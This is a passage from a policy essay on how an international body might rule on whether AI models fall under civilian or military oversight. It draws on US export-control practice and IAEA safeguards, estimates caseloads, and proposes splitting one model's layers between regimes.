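The fourth and fifth steps depart from American practice, in which the State Department's current regulation sets no deadline for a ruling and the department's own officials decide appeals. The last step is necessary because a developer can change a model in a day, which can make a jurisdiction ruling inaccurate, whereas a ruling on a fuel pump can remain accurate for decades.

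In the example, the panel would probably exempt the ministry's planning model and leave the original with the civilian body. The ministry's office copy would also stay with the civilian body, because it has the same weights as the version on sale.

### Secrecy

A defense ministry would be reluctant to tell foreign experts what a model was for. The standard nuclear safeguards agreement for states without nuclear weapons addresses a similar problem by letting a government withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel. The government must inform the International Atomic Energy Agency, agree on reporting arrangements and promise not to use the material in a weapon. The agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it, and inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. Australia and Brazil have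 opened talks with the agency about such arrangements for submarines.

An AI panel could work in a similar way, using the hash to confirm later that a file was the one it had exempted, without seeing the weights. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because inspectors can weigh uranium and detect when some is missing. A hash identifies a file but does not show what the model can do, and copying the file leaves nothing missing.

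Trager and colleagues also warn that states might use a monitoring organization to gain access to the technology of leading laboratories. They propose that national regulators deal with companies while the international organization audits the regulators. If referrals were handled this way, each country would decide its own cases, and auditors would examine a sample of its files. This would protect secrets better than a panel would, but it would leave the first decision to the government that wants the exemption.

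A government could also decline to file, so the panel would see only the models that governments chose to disclose. The compute threshold would help a little, since large training runs need large data centers, but a government could easily hide a small fine-tune.

### No authority above the states

The American procedure works because the President can settle a dispute between departments. No one has comparable authority over governments. Trager and colleagues point out that even the International Atomic Energy Agency can only refer violations to the UN Security Council, which may not act.

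The UN Security Council can address military as well as civilian matters, and in September 2026 it held its first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. But any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. At that meeting, the White House science adviser warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. A government with that view is unlikely to let a foreign panel overrule its defense ministry. There is more room for discussion than for rulings, and all five permanent members fund UNIDIR's new center on AI and security, the head of the institute told reporters.

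A panel without the power to compel governments could still have some influence. If a government ignored a ruling, other members could treat the model as uninspected and refuse imports that depended on it, as the certification proposal would allow. That threat could work against a government that wanted to sell the model or its products abroad. It would not affect a secret system that only one army used, and it would be expensive to carry out against the United States or China.

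### Caseload

The American figures suggest that the number of filings could be manageable at first. Suppose there are 30 models above the threshold and armed forces commission ten versions of each in a year. The panel would receive 300 filings, the same number that the State Department expects. If each took 118 days on average, which was the median in GAO's audit, the number pending at any time would be:

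300 × 118 ÷ 365 ≈ 97

If developers updated each version four times a year and every update needed its own filing, the panel would receive 1,200 filings a year and have about 388 pending at any time. Many rulings would arrive after the ministry had replaced the model. Meeting the 45-day deadline would reduce the backlog to about 148. However, the American departments exceeded the 95-day limit that applied at the time in 62% of the cases GAO audited.

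Disagreement would add to the delay. Commerce and Defense, which serve the same government, gave conflicting advice in 35% of the cases where both made recommendations. Experts from rival countries would probably disagree more often.

The panel could save time by ruling on each program rather than each version. One decision might cover every update to an artillery planner as long as its data, users and connections stayed within stated limits. The ministry would certify each update, and the panel would check a few. The risk is that a series of small additions could turn the planner into a general assistant without any one update exceeding the limits.

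### Letting both regimes apply to one model

Assigning AI models is easier if one model can be split between civilian and military bodies. Export control already splits some products this way. Under the State Department's August 2026 rule, a civil airliner with missile-defense equipment can fall under Commerce while the equipment stays on the munitions list.

For the company and the ministry in the example, the division might be:

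| Layer | Civilian body | Military forum or national defense rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original general-purpose model | Tests it and checks the security of the weights | No role |
| Fine-tuning data and the resulting weights | Receives notice that a military version exists | Govern the data, testing and access |
| Connection to weapons | No role | Govern human control and compliance with the laws of war |
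| Incidents that affect civilian networks | Receives a report | Investigate the military causes |

This arrangement removes much of the incentive to label a model as military. The ministry could keep its fine-tuned version secret, but the original model would still be subject to inspection. Civilian standards would also affect armed forces indirectly, because most military technology depends on civilian products and supply chains, as Trager and colleagues argue. The EU already comes close to this arrangement if its duties for general-purpose models still apply to a model used in an exempt military system.

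The layers are easiest to separate when the ministry adds an adapter, a small file of extra weights that loads alongside the original. Without opening the adapter, the civilian body can then inspect the same original file that the army uses. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the original weights, and nobody can take the military part out afterwards. It can also weaken safeguards that the model had when the civilian body tested it. Passing an inspection before fine-tuning is therefore limited evidence that the military version is safe.

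Two regimes may also give conflicting orders. The civilian body might require a developer to report a serious flaw to every member, while the ministry forbids disclosure because the flaw affects a deployed weapon. A treaty would need a rule for which order takes priority. One option is to let defense secrecy cover how the military uses the model, but still require a short warning about any flaw that also exists in the civilian version. Without that warning, hospitals and banks could keep using a model that an army knew was faulty.

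Incident reporting may be the easiest part to agree on, because a UN member whose power grid fails needs to know what is happening whether the agent responsible came from a company or an army. The United States and China have discussed an alert system for AI safety problems that could threaten national security, according to ABC News. Countries could use such a system to report the harm first and classify the model as civilian or military later.

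The hardest case for the layered approach is a frontier model that a government trains from the beginning for its own armed forces. The civilian body has no commercial original to inspect, and all the layers belong to the ministry. The civilian default would bring such a model into the referral procedure only if the government admitted it existed or other countries detected the training run.
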